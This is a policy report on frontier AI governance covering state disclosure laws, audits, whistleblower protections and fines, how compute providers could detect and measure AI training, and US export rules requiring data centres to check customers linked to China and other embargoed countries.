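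The first disclosures under AB 2013 were on time but gave little detail. Mondaq found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both covered the 12 headings but named no datasets. The law requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted material, and OpenAI wrote that its data includes "data that may be protected by copyright". This may be an honest answer, since much of the text on the web has no clear legal status, but it gives authors almost no information. As of early 2026, Mondaq had seen no documentation from other developers. xAI has sued California, claiming among other things that the law forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation. The statute doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, which makes violations hard to prove.

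In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's published framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, calling the wording ambiguous and arguing that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Under SB 53 a developer must follow a framework that it writes itself, so unclear drafting can work in its favour. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

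Outsiders spotted all these problems because the documents were either public or noticeably missing. California exempts the confidential summaries on internal use from its public records law, so people outside government can't easily tell whether those summaries are late or lack detail.

### Audits, insiders and fines

Akerman argues that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Legislators removed an audit requirement from New York's original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois kept its audit requirement, so from 2028 each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the state's Act. Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company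 manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. In July, DLA Piper (2026) reported that Virginia had ordered a study of outside verification but had not required it.

The Illinois audit rules guard against the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still decides whether to hire the auditor again. The audit tests only whether the developer complied with the Act and with its own framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass. The developer receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, which is the only version the state has a right to see.

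The federal bill would address some of these weaknesses. At least every six months, a licensed outside body would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary could revoke the body's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the body had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The developer would still choose which licensed body to hire. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the audits and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft. A different bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would remove the choice of auditor by requiring developers to submit their models to a government testing programme, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress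 would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explained.

Employees can reveal things an auditor never sees, such as an undocumented test. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about serious dangers or breaches of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The state's special whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on the data team who noticed a false statement in a report would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

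Fines matter most for facts that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover could gain $20 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing a model on schedule. A first fine of $1 million in New York would leave it $19 million ahead even if the state found out. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, so hiding the result would lose money on average if the chance of discovery was above about 7 per cent. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so 60 days of concealment could cost $60 million, and the break-even chance of discovery would be one in three. These figures assume the highest possible fine and leave out lawsuits and lost customers. Even so, the state penalties look too small to deter a large developer alone.

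### Regulating the developer as a whole

The compute used in a single training run is becoming a less reliable trigger for reporting. A developer can now improve a model by letting it use more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. It can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The threshold will cover more models as well, including unremarkable ones. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 will rise from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

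Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law should instead cover large developers as companies, identified for example by their yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of what a regulator cares about, such as security against theft, the use of unreleased models and how a company responds to warnings, concerns the organisation rather than any one model. A company would also know from its own budget that it was covered, without having to calculate the compute used for each release.

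New York now defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the FRONTIER Act adds a spending test. But all these laws still require a model above 10^26 operations, so a rich company that got dangerous results from smaller runs would have no duties under them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could make this gap harder to close.

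Rules based on company size can also miss small firms. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need further legislation. Revenue is a particularly poor guide to a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. Such a laboratory would escape California's extra duties and the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers, which require both the spending and at least some revenue. A test based on spending alone would cover it, and a compute provider's invoices could confirm much of that spending.

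## What a compute provider can observe about a customer's AI work

A compute provider can use its billing records and fault-monitoring data to estimate how much computation a customer used and to make a reasonable guess about whether the customer was training a model. How far a regulator can rely on either estimate depends on the data behind it and on whether the customer could falsify that data.

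### The data a provider holds

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them in late 2023 and early 2024. They sorted the data into five layers and judged how easily a customer could falsify each one.

A provider can see a customer's account details, such as names, billing addresses, bank or card numbers, and the locations and devices from which people log in. A customer can fake much of this, and websites were already advertising AI-generated images of identity documents in 2024. But few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider could investigate each of them as thoroughly as a bank investigates a high-risk client, which sometimes includes commissioning an intelligence report on who owns the client.

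Billing records are hard for a customer to falsify because the provider sets up the machines itself and knows which chips the customer had, how they were connected and for how many hours. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a threshold for customer checks that relies on these records, since a provider can convert billed chip-hours into operations. The records don't show what the chips did, or whether the customer used them at all.

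Compute providers measure the electricity use of a customer's cluster (the group of linked computers that runs its work) and the traffic between its machines to keep the service running properly. Large training runs need fast connections because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, so heavy traffic between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job. A customer could change these patterns, but its work would probably run more slowly or cost more.

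Counters inside each machine record how busy the chips are and how quickly data moves through their memory. Some providers collect these readings, but others may be unable to on "bare metal" rentals, where the customer controls all the software on the machine and the provider controls only the network. Customers could distort the readings, though doing so would probably reduce performance. Very detailed readings also carry a privacy risk, since they can reveal something about the data a customer is processing.

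The innermost layer is the customer's code and data, which a provider would need to see to check training data or safety tests. Providers don't normally inspect this layer unless the customer agrees, the law requires it, or they must do so to keep the cluster running.

Confidential computing might eventually fill part of this gap. Many data-centre chips contain a protected area where a customer can run code without the provider seeing it. The customer could use it to prove one fact, such as that it ran a certain test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated this for auditing AI work in real data centres, and it would still need the customer's cooperation.

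### Four capacities

Heim and colleagues describe four capacities in which a provider could support regulation:

- A *securer* protects customers' models and data from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update their hardware and run firewalls. This stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not expert hackers working for a government.
- A *record keeper* stores information about customers and their use of chips, as providers already do for billing.
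- A *verifier* checks that customers are who they claim to be, and that their use of the chips matches what they have declared.
- An *enforcer* limits or cuts off a customer's access. Closing an account is easy, but a provider generally can't block one particular model, because it can't see which model a customer is running.

A compute provider could report to a regulator as a record keeper, copying figures from its bills, or as a verifier, which requires interpreting the data. Its interpretation may be wrong, just as a bank may misjudge whether a cash deposit is suspicious.

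A provider can also help with enforcement. Heim and colleagues suggest that before releasing enough chips for a very large training run, the provider could ask the developer for proof that it has notified the government. The provider would need to know only how many chips the developer wanted and whether the proof was genuine.

### Telling training from inference

*Workload classification* means inferring from usage data whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. This is possible because these tasks involve different computations. Running a model, called inference, passes data forward through it to produce an answer. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights.

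The extra steps in training, the backward pass and the weight update, affect a chip's power use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. The weight update is limited mostly by memory speed, so the chip's power draw dips briefly during it.

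Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could use such differences:

1. It lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a leading model at reasonable cost and speed. There may be only a few.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each set-up and records their power use, network traffic and chip activity.
3. It uses the recordings to write rules for each type of work, or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new cases.
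4. When a customer asks for one of these set-ups, it checks the customer's identity and asks what the chips are for.
5. It compares the customer's answer with the classifier's result and investigates if the two differ or the classifier is unsure.

A training run for a leading model would probably have several recognisable features at once, which in 2024 were likely to include tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant activity, regular traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. Numerical precision is a less reliable clue. Training was once thought to need higher precision than inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some developers have trained large models at low precision.

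Recent tests have identified AI training with high accuracy on a small scale. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, catching 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work.

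Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip with a probe clamped around its power cables. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. All the recorded training was fine-tuning, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters.

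Neither experiment involved thousands of chips training one model in a working data centre. A large run might be easier to recognise, because the traffic between machines gives the classifier more data. But real customers use a wider variety of software and hardware than researchers do, and new training methods change the patterns, so a provider would have to keep testing and updating its classifier. Customers can also split up or disguise their work, which makes these estimates less reliable for the customers a regulator most wants to find.

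### Why an accurate test can produce mostly false reports

Few customers train models large enough to report, so even a test with a small error rate can give a regulator mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10,000 accounts, 20 of which are used for reportable work. Its test correctly flags 95 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The provider would then report 19 accounts correctly and about 200 wrongly.

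| | Testing all 10,000 accounts | Testing only the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable accounts | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 200 | About 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 9 per cent | About 90 per cent |

If the provider tests every account, more than nine in ten of its reports concern customers who had nothing to report. Someone has to investigate each false report, which may also give the government commercial information about an innocent company. The regulator would have the same trouble as police who receive too many defensive reports from banks.

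The second column shows why providers should filter by size first. The same test gives better results because the provider applies it only to the largest accounts, where reportable work is common. This improvement depends on all 20 reportable accounts being among the largest, and on the test working equally well on large accounts. It may work less well on them, since a big chatbot service also keeps thousands of chips busy.

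This also explains why the published accuracy figures can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 97.4 per cent of the time when it labelled a run as training, but about 60 per cent of their runs were training. With the same error rates, the invented provider would flag all 20 reportable accounts and about 305 others, so only about 6 per cent of its flags would be correct. The comparison is rough, because the researchers classified recordings of up to half a minute, whereas a provider could combine weeks of readings. Combining readings would cancel out random errors but not consistent ones, such as mistaking a scientific simulation for training because it always resembles it.

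Heim and colleagues warn that "even a 5% error rate may be prohibitively high" if each flag leads to a report. The provider can adjust how readily its test flags customers. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a provider to prefer fewer so that it doesn't accuse legitimate customers. If the law leaves the choice to the provider, the test will probably miss more secret training than if the regulator chose.

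### Counting the operations

*Compute accounting* means estimating how many operations a customer's job has used. The simplest method needs four numbers:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data.

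A chip similar to Nvidia's H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If a customer rents 20,000 of them for 90 days, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 but below California's threshold of 10^26.

The provider's bill lists the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but the provider has to estimate utilisation or work it out from counters inside the machines. Utilisation matters more when the customer is close to a threshold. In the example, the total would be under 10^25 operations only if utilisation were below 6.5 per cent, so the bill is nearly enough to show that the customer passed 10^25. The bill can't show whether the customer passed 10^26, which would take utilisation of about 65 per cent.

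The total may also cover several jobs. If the customer used the chips to train ten models of equal size, each would have taken about 6 × 10^24 operations and none would reach either threshold. An estimate based on the bill is therefore an upper limit on the operations used to train any one model. Traffic records can help separate the jobs by showing which machines worked together.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format the customer uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites Nvidia's figures for an older chip, the A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. A provider that doesn't know which format the customer used could misjudge the chip's peak speed by a factor of two.

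A provider and a developer can also count the computation in the same training run differently, even if both are honest. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because this is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes "model FLOP", which count each distinct operation once, from "hardware FLOP", which include the repeats. A developer might calculate 8 × 10^25 from its model's design while the provider's counters show 1.2 × 10^26, putting the two figures on opposite sides of California's threshold. Anyone comparing the two reports would first need to know which count each party used. Reporting chip-hours instead would avoid this discrepancy, but chip-hours on old and new chips represent very different amounts of computation.

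### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

Classification and accounting both work best when a developer trains a model in one long run and then puts it to use. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use. The model writes many answers, a person or program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. While the model is writing, its chips do much the same work as chips that serve the public, so a classifier may label most of the job as inference.

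The mistake can change whether a duty applies. Suppose the customer in the earlier example keeps its 20,000 chips for another 60 days of reinforcement learning and spends three-quarters of that time generating answers. At the same utilisation, this adds about 4 × 10^25 operations and brings the model's total to just over 10^26. California counts compute used to modify a model after the main run. But if the classifier labels the answer generation as inference, the provider would count only about 7 × 10^25.

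It isn't clear how often classifiers would make this mistake. Rahman and Tajdari did not separate reinforcement learning from other training runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test it. Heim and colleagues judged classification likely to be feasible for large initial training runs and large-scale inference, but that judgment did not cover the stage in between, when developers refine a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as fine-tuning and extra computation during use become more powerful.

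A provider could avoid the classification problem by reporting each customer's total operations, whatever the chips were used for. This would work for a start-up but give a regulator very little information about a large developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity that the company uses the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days. OpenAI's total for any month would therefore exceed every threshold in force, whether or not it had trained a model.

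Heim and colleagues point out that the compute used for inference, or running a model, reflects how many copies are running and how fast they work, so a provider might notice a sudden large deployment. It would not know what the copies were doing. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses 20 ways of overseeing AI systems while they are in use, concludes that commercial services already have many of the necessary tools, but that these cover capable and uncooperative users poorly. Coverage is also weaker for models that people run on their own machines.

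### Who owns the chips used for leading models

A provider can report only on work that runs on its chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Reporting duties on these five companies would therefore cover most of the chips. But the companies use many of the chips themselves, and developers differ widely in how much computing power they rent.

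| Developer | Main source of chips | Does an outside firm hold usage records? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Yes, though Microsoft is also a partner |
| Anthropic | Rented from Google and Amazon | Yes, though both are partners and Google is a competitor |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own | No |
| Meta | Mostly its own, some rented from Google and CoreWeave | Only for the rented part |
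| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Its own Colossus data centres | Not for those data centres |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI's rented capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams presumably rely mostly on their parent companies for computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* cover five developers and combine research, training and inference, so they don't show where a company trained any particular model.

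Compute can pass through more than one supplier before it reaches the customer. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. The company running the machines would then have only Microsoft in its customer records, so resale can hide the final customer even when very large companies are involved.

AI companies may shift from renting chips toward owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in having their own chips, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's in 2026. When a cloud company sells chips instead of renting them out, it knows how many it delivered but may no longer be able to see how the buyer uses them.

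### When the provider and the developer are one firm

If Google reports on Google DeepMind, or Meta on its own AI team, the company is reporting on itself. Misreporting would benefit the whole company, because its cloud business and its AI developers both gain from releasing models quickly. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such firms, and extend the concern to close partnerships, such as those between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic.

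Oracle and CoreWeave are more independent of OpenAI than Microsoft is, so a regulator could give more weight to their reports on the developer.

Heim and colleagues suggest overseeing companies that supply their own chips through spot checks, whistleblower schemes, inspections, and licences that a company could lose for breaking the rules. They also suggest a registry of chip sales, which would let a regulator compare the chips a company reports with those it bought. A registry shows the most computation a company could do, but big companies own so many chips that this maximum is far above any threshold. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that a company could still misstate how much of its capacity went into training.

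Readings taken inside the machines don't solve this, because the company controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold for such a company only if the chips had protected hardware that it could not tamper with. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the protected hardware and software needed for this did not yet exist.

A regulator could instead attach its own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp chose a probe on the power cable partly because it doesn't depend on the company's software. The regulator would need physical access to the machines and would probably have to be on site continuously.

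A related method needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one H200 during the work its operator had declared, then had a monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded segments that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if 20,000 chips each raised alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 2,000 an hour and would have to combine signals from many chips before acting. The initial recording must also be complete. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor later flagged almost all idle time.

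Measuring the amount of computation from outside is harder than recognising its type. The energy used by each operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and the location of the data, so the same electricity use can correspond to very different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone give only a loose upper limit on how much undeclared computation a company could have run. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work and observe the chip's settings, but this would require far more access than reading a meter.

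## Rules that make cloud providers and data centres check their customers

A compute provider's records help a regulator only if the law makes the provider examine them or hand them over. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models, but it never adopted the rule. Since 19 November 2026 a different US rule has required a licence before advanced chips in foreign data centres can serve large customers from China and certain other countries. Chip sellers and data centres must check who those customers are, but they don't have to report what anyone is training.

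### The January 2024 proposal

Two presidential orders led to the proposal. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. It targeted hackers who rented American servers, used them to attack American targets and disappeared before investigators could trace their accounts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also created the direct reporting duty for developers, required the department to make American cloud providers report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

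Until the department wrote its own definition, Biden's order limited this to very large projects. The threshold was 10^26 operations, as in the developers' duty, but the machines also had to be in a single data centre, with fast connections and a combined top speed of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and few companies, if any, had that many in one place in 2023.

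The identity checks would have applied far more widely, to any provider of "infrastructure as a service" (rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software). The provider would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses the customer logged in from. It would also have had to look for beneficial owners, which the proposal defined as people who own at least 25 per cent of a customer or have substantial control over it.

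A provider would have had 15 days to report a large training run, starting from the transaction or from the day it learned what the customer was doing. The report would have covered:

- the customer's identity, contact details and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and finish dates
- training practices, including the main type of chip
- the customer's cybersecurity practices

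The provider could have taken the type of chip from its own records and estimated the number of operations from the number of chips and hours used. It would have had to ask the customer for the finish date and the security practices. Much of the report would therefore have consisted of the customer's own statements, which the provider could not have checked.

Foreign resellers would have had similar duties. A reseller would have had to report a run to its American provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to send the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. The provider would also have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran identity checks, and to drop those that refused. This would have let the government identify customers who bought through resellers, but only if the resellers were truthful about customers who were paying them.

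After an investigation, the department could also have told providers to refuse or restrict accounts from a particular country or foreign person. These "special measures" were modelled on a power the Treasury has over foreign banks involved in money laundering.

### The objections to identity checks

Supporters of the proposal argued that investigators need to know the real name of whoever rents a server, and that a government cannot respond to a dangerous foreign training run it doesn't know about. Egan and Heim had also argued in 2023 that checks on cloud customers would allow more precise export controls than blocking chip sales, because a provider can cut off one customer without affecting the others.

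Cloud companies and privacy advocates raised several objections. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would have led to identity checks on Americans too. A store of identity documents is a target for thieves, and sending customers' details to the US government could conflict with privacy law in Europe and elsewhere. The checks would have cost small providers the most, since many of them sell to anyone with an email address and a payment card. Foreign customers who disliked the checks could have moved to a provider in another country. The hackers who prompted the first order could have evaded the checks by using stolen identities or breaking into an honest customer's account.

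Most of these objections concern the checks on ordinary accounts. They matter much less for a customer that wants 100,000 chips, because a provider already investigates a buyer of that size before signing a contract, and a stolen payment card would not be enough to rent that many. The objection about confidentiality still matters for these customers, because the size and dates of a training run are valuable commercial information. A French or Korean developer might reasonably refuse to let its supplier send them to the US government. An agreement to share reports with the developer's own government might have reduced this concern, but the proposal did not require one.

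In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had been the basis for the reports on AI training. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the department may still have a basis for the identity checks. There is no sign of a final rule on either.

### From shipping chips to renting them out

American export rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there began to sell computing power to Chinese customers.

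The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, at first issued a warning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the bureau said in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud providers that train AI for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries was a "red flag". Suppliers were meant to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The bureau did not impose an outright ban on renting computing power to these companies.

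In January 2026 the bureau loosened its policy on selling chips directly to China. It began to review licence applications for chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, having previously expected to refuse them. The licence conditions also cover people who would use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must have strict KYC procedures to keep out banned users, and the licence applicant must list remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is based there.

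This list gives the government names it would not otherwise have, and does so before the chips leave the United States. But the list can only include users the buyer already knows about. A data centre that buys chips in March may not know who will rent them in October, and the applicant has little reason to search for a name that could lead the government to refuse the licence.

### The November 2026 rule

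The Bureau of Industry and Security's next step was a rule on chips in other countries, which it explained in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the official term. The rule doesn't automatically ban the rentals it covers, because the bureau reviews each licence application individually.

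The main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to "covered companies". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

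"Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Under a note to the section, quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller should obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and be able to show it to the bureau. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. According to the article, sellers must also keep these records. Those shipping without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one.

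Nvidia or a server maker would not normally know who rents its chips, so the rule makes it ask the data centre, which must ask its customers. The seller therefore depends on another company's check. If everyone answers honestly, the seller learns what it needs to know, but it can confirm very little of this from its own commercial records.

The duty continues after delivery. For example, a data centre in Norway might buy 2,000 H100 chips for a French customer who later leaves. If the data centre then rents the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, it needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale.

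Data centres that were already serving covered companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. Applicants will have to tell the bureau about their covered customers, so this deadline may produce more new information than any other part of the rule.

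An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. To qualify, according to WilmerHale, the data centre must provide the computing power only for such a system, the system must not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to the bureau. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so the bureau has to trust a report from an exporter that probably can't see what the chips are used for. The data centre may have to rely on classifying workloads, which a customer could try to disguise.

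The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports on the products. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates now has a licence requirement too, with an exception for some approved companies.

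### How much computing power triggers the rule

TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 15,832 (about 990 × 16), so 758 of them are enough to exceed a total of 12,000,000.

At 40 per cent utilisation, these 758 chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers, the chips could work about twice as fast with the same TPP.

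The threshold is therefore far too low to single out the training of leading models. The hypothetical start-up described earlier would exceed the threshold if it had a Chinese parent and rented 2,000 H100s in a foreign data centre, even though those chips would perform only about 2 × 10^24 operations in a month. The bureau also wants to control the running of advanced models, which takes much less capacity than training them.

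Customers need fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, are enough. It also notes that a Biden-era rule that never took effect would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The number of affected customers is therefore likely to grow even if demand does not.

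A customer could still stay below the limit by dividing its work. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share work as a single system, but not across unconnected ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres and have 7,000 chips without reaching the threshold at any of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks. Using them to train a single model would require fast connections between the sites, which might make them "linked", but the company could run ten smaller training jobs or a chatbot with many users without such connections. No data centre operator could detect the total, because each would see only the 700 chips it rented out.

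It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each covered customer or to all of them together. The introduction to the rule describes computing power for "an entity", but WilmerHale reads the limit as counting the combined access that covered companies receive at a data centre. A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of eight unrelated Chinese firms exceeds the limit on WilmerHale's reading, but not if the bureau counts each firm separately.

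### What the government learns

The American measures would give the government very different information about the same customer.

| | January 2024 proposal | January 2026 rule on sales to China | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never adopted | Adopted | In force, open for comment |
| Who must check | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | The buyer of the chips | Chip sellers and foreign data centres |
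| Whom they look for | All foreign customers | Banned users, and remote users linked to China and seven other places | Companies linked to 22 countries and Macau |
| What the government receives | A report on each large training run by a foreign customer | A list of known remote users with the licence application | Licence applications, and reports on some exempt sales |
| What it learns about the training | Size, dates, chips and security | Nothing | At most what the applicant says about the planned use |

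Under the November rule, a Canadian company could train a model with 10^26 operations in Iceland, and the bureau would receive no report of the customer, the model or the run. The bureau can therefore learn almost nothing from the rule about developers from most of the world, however large their models are. For covered companies, a licence application should at least show who wants the capacity and for what purpose. The bureau can attach conditions to licences, so it could require reports on training from particular data centres, but only from licence applicants.

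The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, according to the National Law Review, because the chips in them haven't been exported. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered American providers that rented such chips to foreign customers. A Chinese company's large training run in Texas might therefore have led to a report under that proposal, but section 744.24 doesn't require one.

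The government mostly receives information about honest companies. A data centre that knowingly serves a Chinese customer without a licence will not report itself, although the bureau can find it in other ways, for instance by comparing its chip purchases with its declared customers. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports might help. The seller's records could also help afterwards, once investigators know which data centre to examine.

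### How the real user disappears

The rule covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't legally avoid it by renting through another firm. In practice, the data centre has to find out about the Chinese company, and its information becomes less reliable as the number of firms between them grows.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained the use of about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. A server maker had sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which then provided the computing power to INF Tech. The arrangement was apparently legal, so the parties had little reason to disguise it. The racks would have about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new limit, so a similar deal would now need a licence, and a customer that expected a refusal would have a reason to conceal its name.

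In a hypothetical case, a Chinese games company wants 2,000 H100s and pays a broker in Singapore, which sets up a new company there with two local directors. The new company signs a contract with a reseller, which rents the chips from a Malaysian data centre. The data centre's records name the reseller, and the reseller's records name the Singapore company and its directors. The broker knows who is paying, but it has no chips and may never have dealt with the data centre. A check that stops at the names on the contracts would find no link to China.

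Suppose that each of the three firms in this chain would identify and pass on the true customer nine times out of ten, and that their mistakes are independent. The data centre would then get a true answer only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the broker has falsified documents, however, they can mislead every firm further along, and checking the same documents again will not help.

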